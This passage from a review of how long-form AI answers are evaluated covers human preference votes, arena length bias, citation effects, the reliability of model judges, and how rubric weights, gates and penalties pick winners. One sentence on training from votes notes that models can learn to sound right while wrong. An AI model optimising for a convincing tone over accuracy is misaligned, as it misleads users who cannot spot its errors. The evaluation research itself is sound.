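A weight gives the effect of one unit, so it depends on the scale. *LFQA-HP-1M* lists factuality as running from 0 to 1 in its table of definitions, but its text describes rescaling continuous scores to run from 1 to 5. If factuality runs from 0 to 1, going from the worst possible score to the best would raise an even chance of winning to just 51%. If it runs from 1 to 5, the same improvement is four units and would raise the chance to 55%. A single point of coherence raises it to 64%, and four points to 91%. Factuality therefore has a small effect on either scale. Over the full range, coherence counts 45 times as much if factuality runs from 0 to 1, and 11 times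 as much if it runs from 1 to 5.

The two answers in a real pair seldom differ by the full range of a feature. If nearly all the answers in the sample were about equally accurate, factuality could not have decided many votes, even if people cared about it a great deal. Comparing the features fairly requires knowing how much each one typically varied within a pair.

Errors in measurement also shrink a weight. Suppose that people's choices do depend on factuality, but the checker's scores are partly random. Some of the differences the regression sees then have nothing to do with the answers, so the link between score and choice looks weaker than it is. As a rough rule:

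> estimated weight ≈ true weight × share of the measured variation that is real

Noise makes up a larger share of the difference between two answers' scores than of the scores themselves, because subtracting cancels much of what the true scores have in common but none of the noise. If 80% of the variation in individual scores is real, and the true scores of paired answers have a correlation of 0.6, then only about 62% of the variation in the differences is real. In that case, correcting for the noise would raise the weight for factuality from 0.052 to about 0.085.

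The factuality scores were probably noisy. VeriScore wrongly flagged most of the supported sentences in the *DeepFact* tests, although on harder material, and Jahan and colleagues ran it with a smaller model to save money. But for noise alone to hide a true weight as large as coherence's, about 91% of the measured variation would have to be random. The completeness ratings were noisy too, since the prompt used to produce them was about 70% accurate on a set of biomedical questions, so completeness's weight of 0.41 may also be too low.

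When features overlap, the regression can also attribute one feature's effect to another. The negative weight for relevance is a warning sign, since people surely don't prefer irrelevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers score well on relevance but lose votes, or that relevance barely differed within pairs. Alternatively, the model's ratings for coherence, completeness and relevance may all partly reflect one general impression. The regression then couldn't reliably separate their effects, and could push one weight up and another below zero. This may have inflated coherence's weight of 0.59.

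Finally, Reddit voters weren't asked to check facts, and a joke or an early reply can collect votes for reasons unrelated to its quality. To check their method, Xu and colleagues had their experts compare Reddit answers that had many upvotes with answers that had few. The experts preferred the more popular answer only 62.4% of the time. We also can't tell from a vote how much someone would have minded an error they didn't notice. So although the weight of 0.05 is good evidence that factual accuracy, as VeriScore measures it, does little to predict forum votes, it is weak evidence that people are indifferent to accuracy.

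### Model judges on the same votes

Jahan and colleagues also tested how well three language models could predict the human choices:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the nine features | 68.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o, with definitions of the nine features | 69.8 |

The test set appears to have contained 1,416 pairs, which gives each figure a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the methods are practically tied. A formula with nine numbers predicts votes as well as these judges. Newer models might do better, but perhaps not by much, since people's choices are hard to predict. Three experts who judged 100 pairs from another voting site, Search Arena, agreed with the original voter only 68% of the time, excluding ties.

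The judges were also inconsistent. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. GPT-4o broke this rule in 4.7% of cases, Llama in 12.2% and Gemini in 15.3%. A judge choosing at random would break it in about half of the cases that can be tested. Swapping the order of the two answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama by about two points and hardly changed GPT-4o's. These accuracy figures understate the effect of order, because a judge can change its choice on many pairs and still get about the same number right.

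The model judges also tended to pick longer answers. GPT-4o picked the longer answer in 248 of the 419 pairs where it disagreed with the human choice. Gemini's figures were similar, while Llama's tendency was small enough to be chance.

Two further tests altered the wording of the answers. Replacing words with synonyms lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.6%, and introducing small misspellings lowered it by 10.7%. Jahan and colleagues hold that neither change should affect the verdict. That is reasonable for good synonyms, but a human reader might also mark down an answer full of misspelled key words. None of these tests shows whether a judge detects false statements. Testing that requires answers with planted errors.

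### Public votes and the effect of length

In public arenas, people vote on answers to their own questions. A visitor types a question, reads two answers from unnamed models and picks one. The site then estimates each model's strength from all the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a relative of the regression above. Researchers can add features of the answers, such as length, to separate a model's strength from its style:

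> log-odds of A winning = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ × difference in the feature

If γ is positive, voters tend to favour answers with more of that feature, even after accounting for which models wrote them. Site operators use this "style control" to estimate how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting.

Longer answers have an advantage in every arena for which *SciArena* (2025) reports a figure. *SciArena*, a site for questions about scientific literature, has a length coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena. It concludes that its own votes are less biased and more reliable. However, GPT-4o's longer biographies also contained many more correct facts, which a voter might want, so correcting for length removes some of the reward for comprehensiveness as well as the reward for padding.

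How much voters reward length seems to depend on the question. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the length coefficient for simple factual questions was 0.156, less than half the overall figure. We would expect this if people want short answers to simple questions, and it counts against the idea that voters reward length automatically.

Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe the French government's arena, which had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. They warn that voters may favour answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that contain more emojis. A model that replies faster may seem more reliable, and some people may vote without reading both answers. These warnings rest mainly on other research and experience of running the site, so they don't show how many votes each bias changes. The site also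 publishes its data, which makes people reluctant to enter confidential questions, and the data include little about law and health care, where errors can be especially harmful.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations should help voters to spot errors, because they show where to check. Miroyan and colleagues tested whether voters reward good citations in particular. Search Arena compares models that search the web, and it collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks. For roughly 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to split the answers into claims and decide whether each cited page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. *SciArena* contains a similar analysis of votes by 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training:

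| Feature of the answer | Coefficient in Search Arena | Coefficient in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (with contradicting) |
| More contradicting citations | No clear effect | (counted above) |

Search Arena's voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. With a coefficient of 0.27, a difference of one standard unit raises an even chance of winning to about 57%. The researchers who voted in SciArena penalised bad citations about as strongly as they rewarded good ones. They knew the subject and had practised the task, and both models in each pair worked from the same retrieved passages, which may have made a misused source easier to spot.

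Neither result proves that the citations caused the votes. Some of the "irrelevant" pages in Search Arena were on a related topic, and the claim differed only subtly from the source, so even a voter who opened the page might have been satisfied. Few people seem to open cited pages. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which participants hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system. They were still mostly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

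Voters can favor an answer just because it has more citations. *OmniScientist* (2025), which describes a platform for AI-assisted research, reports that literature reviews with more citations consistently won, even when they discussed each work only briefly. Reviews that focused on interpreting a few important works often lost.

A later analysis, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), partly contradicts this. It used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena and separated the number of citations from their diversity, meaning how evenly an answer drew on different sources. A typical increase in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while a typical increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The small positive effect of citation count in *SciArena* may therefore have come from answers that used more sources,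 not from answers that cited the same ones repeatedly.

Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in 169 comparisons from another dataset, ResearchQA. People in those comparisons also penalised answers by 10.1 points when the citations didn't match the reference list, a fault readers can catch without opening a source. Longer answers had an advantage of 21.4 points, but the same two models wrote every pair, so part of that advantage may come from which model wrote the answer rather than from its length.

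The four model judges that Hou and colleagues tested also favoured diverse citations, but did not show people's strong dislike of mismatched ones. The judges couldn't open the sources. When the researchers altered the reference lists, wrong but plausible years reduced the judges' preference for an answer more than impossible future years did, which suggests that the judges were not simply detecting false references.

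### What a vote can and cannot tell

The main argument for preference votes is that they reflect needs that no checklist contains. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they intended. In Xu and colleagues' study, the most common deciding factor was ease of understanding, which a list of required facts doesn't measure. Voters also have a weaker preference for length on simple factual questions, which suggests that they respond to what a question calls for.

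Votes can also reflect the quality of information. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chat site, with the citations hidden. Neither version clearly won overall across 544 votes, but people preferred the version with search on factual questions. Since they saw no citations, they must have preferred something in the text itself. It may have been the accuracy, or only the precise figures and dates that searching tends to add.

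The main argument against votes is that people can't weigh an error they haven't noticed. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed most factual errors even when asked to find them, and did worst when the text had a confident tone. The citation results from Search Arena suggest that adding sources doesn't fix this if voters don't open them. Collecting more votes doesn't help either, because a confident tone misleads many voters in the same direction. This matters most when developers train models on the votes, since the models can then learn to sound right even when they are wrong.

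Disagreement among experts is a different problem from missed errors. Two specialists may both see that one answer is fuller and the other more careful, yet choose differently, without either making a mistake that better evidence would correct. A single preference label doesn't show this disagreement or a missed error.

Hou and colleagues recommend giving raters both explicit criteria for citations and tools that display the relevant passage from each source. The tools help raters see an error but leave them to decide how much it matters. Written criteria can also influence that decision, as the guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* do by putting correctness ahead of clarity.

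## Whether model judges can tell the criteria apart

A model judge can score an answer separately for factual accuracy, completeness and clarity, but the scores are useful only if each measures its own criterion. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers marked irrelevant texts down for factual errors, even though those texts were no less accurate than the others. A model judge could make the opposite mistake and give a well-written falsehood a high score for accuracy.

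To test whether a model judge can tell the criteria apart, researchers change a single property of an answer and see which scores change. Scores on ordinary answers can't show this, because a careful answer is often accurate, complete and clear at once.

### Changing one property at a time

Suppose an answer about missed doses of Saxenda contains all five must-have statements and no errors. A judge that can tell the criteria apart should respond to edits like this:

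| Edit | Factuality | Comprehensiveness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the false claim that patients must inject on an empty stomach | Falls | Same | Same |
| Replace the three-day rule with advice to restart at the full dose | Falls | Falls | Same |
| Delete the three-day rule | Same | Falls | Same |
| Shuffle the sentences | Same | Same | Falls |
| Repeat several sentences at the end | Same | Same | Falls |

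Replacing a required fact with a false statement makes an answer worse on both hallucination and comprehensiveness, so a test that only swaps facts can't show whether the judge detected the false statement or the missing fact.

The edits in *BabelJudge* (2026) include cutting an answer's last sentences, changing numbers and repeating sentences. Repetition is a good test of whether a judge rewards length, because it makes the answer both longer and worse. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) adds edits that shouldn't affect the score, such as a new layout or a paraphrase.

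### False statements and missing facts

Judges detect false statements much better than omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight versions of a judge on AI-written clinical notes, comparing its verdict on each damaged note with its verdict on an undamaged copy. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the damage was added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

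The 0.50 came from a judge that gave a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness alone. That is the right result, since deleting a fact doesn't make the rest of a note unfaithful. The 0.63 is worrying because that judge also had to assess completeness and gave its scores over eight samples. It did somewhat better on critical facts (0.68) than on peripheral ones (0.57). It was close to guessing (0.53) when the note still restated the deleted fact elsewhere, although a reader might still have found the fact in some of those notes.

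*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a larger gap between catching errors and catching omissions when models reviewed answer keys, lists of acceptable answers. The researchers added two wrong entries to a key or removed two right ones. The reviewing models caught 71–86% of the wrong entries but only 10–15% of the omissions. The largest model did better on omissions only by proposing many unsupported additions. These figures are for a single model reviewing without extra information, but a stronger reviewer that could see all the candidate entries still had more trouble with omissions than with wrong entries.

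A model judge, like a patient, probably struggles to notice a missing fact because nothing in the answer points to it. A rubric that names the fact solves this problem. But if a model wrote the rubric, a second model reviewing it will probably remove wrong criteria without adding the missing ones.

Detecting an error is also easier than judging how serious it is. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, had a model rewrite correct answers in four steps, adding errors at each step, so a sound factuality score should fall each time. In an answer about the Fourth of July holiday, the first step moves the Declaration of Independence to August, and by the last, the colonies are escaping Spanish rule.

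RAGAS, a tool that splits an answer and a reference answer into claims and compares them, followed the decline better than judges that scored the whole answer directly. The most damaged version of the example also reads oddly (it calls a new nation "the United States of the Colonies"), so the prose may explain part of any fall in the scores. Gharsallah and colleagues also describe FBI, a 2024 test with 2,400 altered answers, in which judges missed on average more than half of the drops in quality. The judges did better with a reference answer.

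### DREAM

An answer can also become wrong because the facts change. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice this in research reports, using 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. For each question, an AI agent wrote one report with current information from December 2025, one without sources published after January 2025, and one without sources published after January 2024.

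The reports were scored with two methods, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main model. In RACE, from the earlier benchmark DeepResearch Bench, a model writes criteria for each question without searching the web. In DREAM, an agent first researches the question and turns the essential facts into yes-or-no questions. A model then checks the report against them, and the coverage score is the share of "yes" answers.

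| Average score | Current report | January 2025 cutoff | January 2024 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE comprehensiveness | 50.0 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| RACE insight | 50.5 | 48.8 | 41.7 |
| DREAM coverage | 79.4 | 44.8 | 22.3 |

On 10 of the 20 questions, RACE gave the report with the January 2025 cutoff a higher comprehensiveness score than the current report. For a question about the current pope, the earlier cutoff raised the RACE score from 48 to 54 but lowered the DREAM score from 64 to zero. The scores differ because of the criteria. For TikTok, RACE's criterion is whether the report gives the deadline for selling the US business, which an expired deadline can satisfy, while DREAM's requires the report to give the deadline as January 23, 2026.

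DREAM's scores were almost bound to fall, because a report can't mention events later than its sources. The test is therefore good evidence that a list of required facts must be current, but weaker evidence about the judge that applies the list. The agent that writes the questions searches the web, but the judge doesn't.

Ben Avraham and colleagues also planted flaws such as circular arguments and cherry-picked evidence in ten reports while keeping the prose fluent. DREAM's reasoning score, which comes from an agent that looks up evidence, fell by about 40% on average. RACE's score fell by about 9%, and several of the flawed reports outscored the sound ones.

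The test of DREAM's factuality score paired 15 true claims with 15 false ones, each with a web page that supported it. As false claims replaced more of the true ones, the score from a checker that only compares claims with their citations stayed at about 100%, while DREAM's factuality score fell almost in step with the share of false claims. The result doesn't prove that a judge needs to search, because many of the false claims are famous myths, such as a flat Earth and staged moon landings, which a model would probably recognise from memory.

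The formula for DREAM's factuality score also leaves a gap:

> factuality = (supported claims + ½ × partly supported claims) ÷ (supported + partly supported + contradicted claims)

Claims that the judge can't verify don't count toward the score. A report with 18 supported claims, 2 contradicted ones and 10 unverifiable ones scores 18 ÷ 20, or 90%. An invented detail lowers the score only if some source contradicts it. *DeepResearchEval* has the opposite problem, since it penalizes unknown claims as much as wrong ones.

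### Style and length

Early judges were biased towards style. Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji (2023) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 scored their own false passages above true ones written by people when told to rate general quality. Part of this bias came from the criterion in the prompt. When told instead to rate how well a passage answered the question, GPT-3.5 preferred the true passages, but LLaMA 2 still favoured its own on one of the two datasets.

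Newer judges still show these preferences in some settings. On the forum questions in *LFQA-HP-1M*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards longer answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), even small judges showed no length bias when they had a rubric and official answers to exam questions. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Exam questions, though, have clearer answers than most questions people ask chatbots.

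Model judges have even more trouble telling the criteria apart in research reports. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (November 2026) sorted the wrong verdicts of three judges (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) by cause. Problems such as mistaking tidy organisation for depth, or breadth for coverage, caused about 19% of the errors on Chinese research reports, compared with under 2% on English scientific questions. None of these judges is among the strongest current models, which may do better.

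Fluency can also affect how a model judges accuracy. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), judges saw an answer and the reasoning that led to it. Inserting four true statements into the reasoning made almost every judge more likely to reject the answer. The insertions broke the flow without adding anything false, which suggests that the judges took smooth reasoning as a sign of a correct answer. But a human examiner might also become suspicious of an argument full of stray facts.

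### What a judge can check without searching

A judge that can't search can use only the answer, any reference material it receives, and what it learned in training. If it never learned a fact, it has to rely on plausibility: whether a number is about the right size, whether the claim fits the rest of the answer, and whether it sounds like something an expert would write. It will therefore accept a convincing fabrication, and it may reject a true claim that is surprising.

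In one case from *DeepResearch RewardBench*, two reports gave the same real figure, 15.446 billion yuan, but the judge flagged it as fabricated in only one of them. Gaps in knowledge and misjudged sources together caused over 30% of the judges' errors on the scientific questions.

Search can fill such gaps, although it also introduces the errors of claim-checking pipelines. *DREAM* measures the benefit of search most clearly for the yes-or-no questions used to check coverage. Human raters scored how easy these questions were to verify, from 0 to 1. Questions from a model working alone averaged 0.73, those from an agent without search 0.75, and those from an agent with search 0.91. Almost all of the gain therefore came from searching rather than from working in several steps. Search also requires more computing and slows scoring, which Ben Avraham and colleagues acknowledge but don't quantify.

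Other tools check the wording of an answer instead of its truth. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, had models turn written criteria into Python programs, some of which could call software that finds names, detects negation or measures reading difficulty. The programs then chose between pairs of answers, for which guessing would be right half of the time:

| Method | HealthBench (%) | ArgQuality (%) | HelpSteer (%) | Average seconds |
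|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no rubric | 64 | 90 | 79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 52 | 76 | 62 | 1.69 |
| Best program without text tools | 53 | 82 | 75 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Best program with text tools | 52 | 91 | 74 | 0.12–0.91 |

The fastest programs were 192 times as fast as the Qwen judge. On ArgQuality, which concerns argument quality, the best program matched GPT-5.5. On HealthBench's medical questions, no program did much better than guessing, and the text tools didn't help. The table slightly overstates the programs' performance because it takes the best of three or six on each benchmark.

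The Saxenda example shows why medicine is difficult for such programs. A program might test for the three-day rule by looking for "three days" and "healthcare provider". The full answer contains both phrases, but it tells patients to restart at the usual dose and says they needn't contact their provider. A negation detector might catch the statement about the provider, but it wouldn't catch the wrong dose unless the program also contained the right one.

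In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) give a small model judge a Python interpreter. The judge reads the answer to assess qualities such as relevance, and can run up to three programs to check requirements such as word limits. In one test, the user asked for an answer with at least 15 letter p's, and the two answers had 16 and 13. The judge counted them with a program and chose correctly in all six runs, while a judge that only read the answers chose wrongly in all six.

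Over eleven sets of answer pairs, the best version of the judge averaged 69.1%, and the strongest rival averaged 66.3%. Its lead was largest on following instructions. Most of its improvement over the original model came from training, since that model averaged only 57.0% with the same tool. On pairs that test knowledge, the trained judge scored 64.4%, below the 69.5% of a much larger judge without tools. Repeating each judgement five times raised the trained judge's average to 73.8% but took roughly five times as much computation.

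### Three scores for the same clinical answer

Even a judge that applies its criteria perfectly will give conflicting scores if the criteria permit different things. AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, had models answer questions about patients' hospital records. A judge, Qwen2.5-32B, compared each answer with a reference answer and gave three scores from 1 to 5:

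- Correctness falls when the answer contradicts the reference. Extra details that are compatible with it cost nothing.
- Completeness falls when the answer leaves out something in the reference, and the judge ignores extra details.
- Faithfulness falls when a statement has no support in the reference or in established medical knowledge.

Suppose the reference lists a patient's fever, and the answer lists a fever and a headache. The answer gets full marks for correctness and completeness. If the headache is invented, only the faithfulness score can fall. AlMannaa and colleagues found this pattern in real answers. One got the main claim right and answered the whole question, but added a recommendation that the evidence did not support. Another gave the right main complaint but added an extra symptom.

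The choice of measure also changed which model won. On 962 questions that required information from several hospital documents, they compared QwQ-32B, a model that reasons before answering, with Qwen2.5-32B:

| Measure | QwQ-32B (%) | Qwen2.5-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, scored by the judge | 81.0 | 77.0 |
| Entailment between answer and reference | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| Similarity to the reference | 82.2 | 82.6 |

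QwQ's lead on correctness was statistically significant, but it trailed on the other two measures. AlMannaa and colleagues attribute this to answers that add details missing from the reference but compatible with it. Those details could still be false, and the comparison doesn't include faithfulness, so QwQ may have added useful information, made-up details or both.

Strict comparison with a reference also has problems. One answer said "no risk" where the reference said "low acute risk", and the entailment model labelled the pair a contradiction. AlMannaa and colleagues treat this as oversensitivity to phrasing, but the difference might matter to a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home.

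The three scores also overlap in their definitions. Under the correctness prompt, the judge is to penalise only contradictions and factual errors, but then also to lower the score for missing information, which the completeness score is meant to measure. The judge's scores were strongly correlated, perhaps partly because of this overlap. The judge's overall impression of an answer may also have influenced all three.

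### Scoring criteria separately or together

When a rater's impression of one quality influences their scores for others, psychologists call it the halo effect, and they have documented it in people since 1920. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found a similar tendency in model judges, which gave an answer similar scores on several qualities even when some were objectively weaker. Scoring each quality independently reduced the problem but required more work from the judge.

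*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) scores each criterion separately for its main results for this reason. With a 15-criterion rubric, the judge has to read the question and answer 15 times. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, avoids this repetition by giving the judge all the criteria at once and requiring a yes or no on each. The judge still gives a separate verdict on each criterion, but the other criteria are also in its prompt.

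It's hard to say how large the halo effect is in model judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) estimated how far 12 judges' scores for different qualities of student essays moved together beyond what the essays' real quality explained. The judges' average halo effect was 0.116 above the human baseline of 0.148, just over the margin of 0.10 the researchers had set in advance. Only five of the 12 exceeded that margin individually. On two other essay sets, no judge showed a larger halo effect than the worse of two human raters. The estimates also depend heavily on the statistical method. Estimates for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

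Separate scoring can't remove the effect entirely, because the judge still reads the whole answer each time and may react to the answer as a whole instead of to the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing the meaning of HealthBench criteria while leaving the conversations and answers unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time, but Gemma's verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs and LLaMA's in 32.2%. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers' manual check was only qualitative, so some may not have been true opposites. But such mistakes would have to be very common to account for most of the unchanged verdicts.

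## How the weights in a rubric decide which answer wins

A judge that scores each criterion separately produces several numbers for every answer, and someone has to combine them to name a winner. Most rubrics use a weighted sum:

> score = w₁ × factuality + w₂ × coverage + w₃ × clarity

The weights add up to 1. Take three answers to the same question, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Factuality | Coverage | Clarity |
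|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

A has no errors but leaves out half of the required facts. B includes most of them and makes some mistakes. C is the easiest to read and the least accurate. Each of them wins under one of these sets of weights:

| Weights (factuality / coverage / clarity) | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.64 | A |
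| 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.64 | B |
| 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 | C |

In the top row, moving just 0.02 of the weight from factuality to coverage would make B the winner.

The ratio of two weights determines how large a gain on one criterion must be to offset a loss on the other. If factuality has a weight of 0.6 and coverage 0.3, a loss of 0.1 on factuality cancels a gain of 0.2 on coverage. If the weights are swapped, the same loss cancels a gain of only 0.05. A plain average weights the two equally, so a loss of 0.1 cancels a gain of 0.1, and answer B wins.

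### Weights that nobody chose

Rubric writers can set weights without meaning to. If every criterion is worth one point, a rubric with six criteria on facts, three on coverage and one on clarity has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the writers add five criteria on layout and tone, then clarity, layout and tone together make up 40% of the score, up from 10% for clarity alone. *Dr. Bench* (2025), a test of research reports, limits this effect by giving every question a total of 30 points, which experts divide among at least eight criteria according to importance. Points for a new criterion must therefore come from the others.

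Differences in scale have a similar effect. Suppose an evaluator adds up the three scores with equal weights but records clarity on a scale from 1 to 5. A's clarity becomes 4.2, B's 3.8 and C's 5, and the totals are 5.7, 5.5 and 6.2. C wins because going from the lowest to the highest clarity score now changes the total four times as much as doing the same for factuality. Converting every score to the same scale before adding them up prevents this.

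Even on a common scale, a criterion has little influence if all the answers score about the same on it. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scored reports from 16 AI systems on seven dimensions, each from 1 to 10. The overall scores match a plain average of the seven, so each dimension has a weight of one-seventh. But the systems' scores for information integrity, which covers factual and citation accuracy, ranged from 1.07 to 6.97, while their ethics scores ranged from 6.85 to 7.97. Information integrity could therefore change a system's overall score by up to 0.84 points, and ethics by only 0.16.

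For example, GPT-5.2 with reasoning but no web search has the highest average on the five dimensions that concern the report itself, such as analysis and structure, but it ranks eighth overall because it does badly on the two that concern outside information. That may well be the right result, since a reader needs sources, but it doesn't follow from the equal weights alone. Dividing each dimension's scores by their spread would even out the dimensions' influence, but it would also magnify trivial differences in ethics scores and make the results depend on which systems were tested.

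The weights can also change when a judge can't assess a criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes scoring software that lets a judge mark a criterion as impossible to assess. One setting then leaves that criterion out of the score. If factuality, coverage and clarity have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the judge can't assess factuality, coverage gets 75% of the weight and clarity gets 25%. Other settings count the criterion as failed or give partial credit.

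### Gates, penalties and ranked priorities

A weighted sum allows strength on one criterion to make up for any weakness on another. Evaluators who don't want this can use a penalty, a gate or a ranked list of priorities. With weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, B beats A by 0.85 to 0.68, but each of these rules can reverse the result:

| Rule | Effect on the example | Winner | What the rule forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
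| Weighted sum | B's coverage makes up for its errors | B | Nothing |
| Penalty of 0.2 for a serious error | B falls to 0.65 | A | Making up for a serious error cheaply |
| Gate at 0.9 for factuality | B and C are out | A | Making up for a failed gate at all |
| Ranked priorities, factuality first | A leads on factuality, so nothing else counts | A | Trading any factuality for coverage or clarity |

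The effect of a penalty depends on its size. A penalty of 0.1 would leave B ahead, while a large enough penalty works like a gate. *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research tasks from the AI search company Perplexity, deducts between 50 points for harmful clinical guidance and 500 for dangerous medical recommendations. No positive criterion is worth more than 20 points, and a medical task averages about 29 positive criteria, so the most an answer could typically earn is under 600 points, and probably much less. A 500-point penalty would therefore cancel almost any score.

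*DRACO* scores cannot fall below zero, so an answer with one dangerous recommendation can get the same score as an answer with three. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reused the rubrics without this floor, so such answers can get different scores, but one very bad answer has more effect on a system's average. Over 100 tasks, scoring −150 instead of 50 on one of them lowers the average by two points. The paper's own system, which combines answers from three models, finished only 0.47 points ahead of the best of the three.

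The main drawback of a gate is that it rejects good answers when the fact-checker makes mistakes. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are flawless, the other 20 contain one false claim each, and every answer makes 40 claims. The checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 1% of true ones. A gate that rejects every answer with a flagged claim would remove about 19 of the flawed answers and about 26 of the flawless ones. In a weighted sum where factuality counts for 0.6, one false alarm would lower a flawless answer's score by 0.015.

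This gate also favours short answers. A flawless answer with 10 claims has a 90% chance of passing, compared with 67% for one with 40. Evaluators can reduce wrongful failures by reserving gates for errors that could cause serious harm and by having a person confirm each failure. Current judges seem to need some confirmation. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash give yes-or-no verdicts on the factual accuracy of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, and 13 of the verdicts were wrong.

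Ranked priorities are stricter still, because a lower criterion counts only when answers tie on every higher one. If factuality ranks first, an answer with a factuality score of 0.99 and full coverage loses to one with a score of 1.00 and hardly any coverage. Measured scores seldom tie exactly, so the lower criteria would almost never matter. Treating small differences as ties fixes this but can leave no winner. Suppose answers X, Y and Z score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 on factuality and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on coverage, and any factuality gap up to 0.25 counts as a tie. Then Y beats X on coverage, Z beats Y on coverage, and X beats Z on factuality.

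### How published rubrics share out the points

Most published rubrics for long answers use weighted sums, some with penalties. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 2,593 criteria for 101 questions, with weights from −5 to +5. An answer's score is the points it earns, minus any penalties, divided by the total of the positive weights. Criteria worth 4 or 5 points are mandatory, and under the paper's definition an answer that misses one is "fundamentally flawed or incorrect".

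When a rubric score is the points earned divided by the points available, an answer can fail a mandatory criterion and still score well. If a question has one mandatory criterion worth 5 points and five optional ones worth 2 points each, an answer that meets only the optional criteria scores 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. That is about the same as the 67.7% average of Gemini Deep Research, the best system in Sharma and colleagues' test. They acknowledge that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or just a lack of polish, which is a good reason to report the mandatory criteria separately.

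Gemini reportedly gave 111 citations with 81% accuracy, while Perplexity gave 31 with 90%. If each accurate citation earned one point, Gemini would win unless each inaccurate one lost it more than about three and a half points. Someone collecting leads for a literature search might accept that many inaccurate citations, but a lawyer preparing a court filing would not.

*ResearcherBench* (2025) grades reports on 65 questions about AI research against 931 criteria, each worth from 1 point for a nice-to-have detail to 3 points for a core finding. Its coverage score is the share of these points that a report earns. This score leaves out factual accuracy, which *ResearcherBench* measures with two other scores. Faithfulness measures whether citations support their claims, and groundedness measures how much of the content has citations.

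| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.703 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.693 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

OpenAI leads Gemini by 0.01 points on coverage but trails it by 0.25 points on groundedness. In a weighted sum of these two scores, OpenAI would win only if coverage had more than 96% of the weight. Its coverage lead is also fragile. When Rao and Callison-Burch rescored the systems with two newer judges, Gemini came first with both.

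Each HealthBench criterion carries from −10 to +10 points and falls under one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. Because points are assigned to criteria rather than axes, an axis has more influence on questions where it has many criteria or its criteria carry many points. *LifeSearch* (2026) is structured similarly, with 4,014 criteria in seven dimensions and weights from 0 to 1.

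Wu and colleagues give the exact division of the 3,934 criteria they took from *DRACO*. The table combines it with the weight ranges that Zhong and colleagues published and the points that Wu and colleagues' system earned:

| Section | Criteria | Share of criteria (%) | Positive / negative criteria per task | Weight range | Positive points earned, out of 100 available in total |
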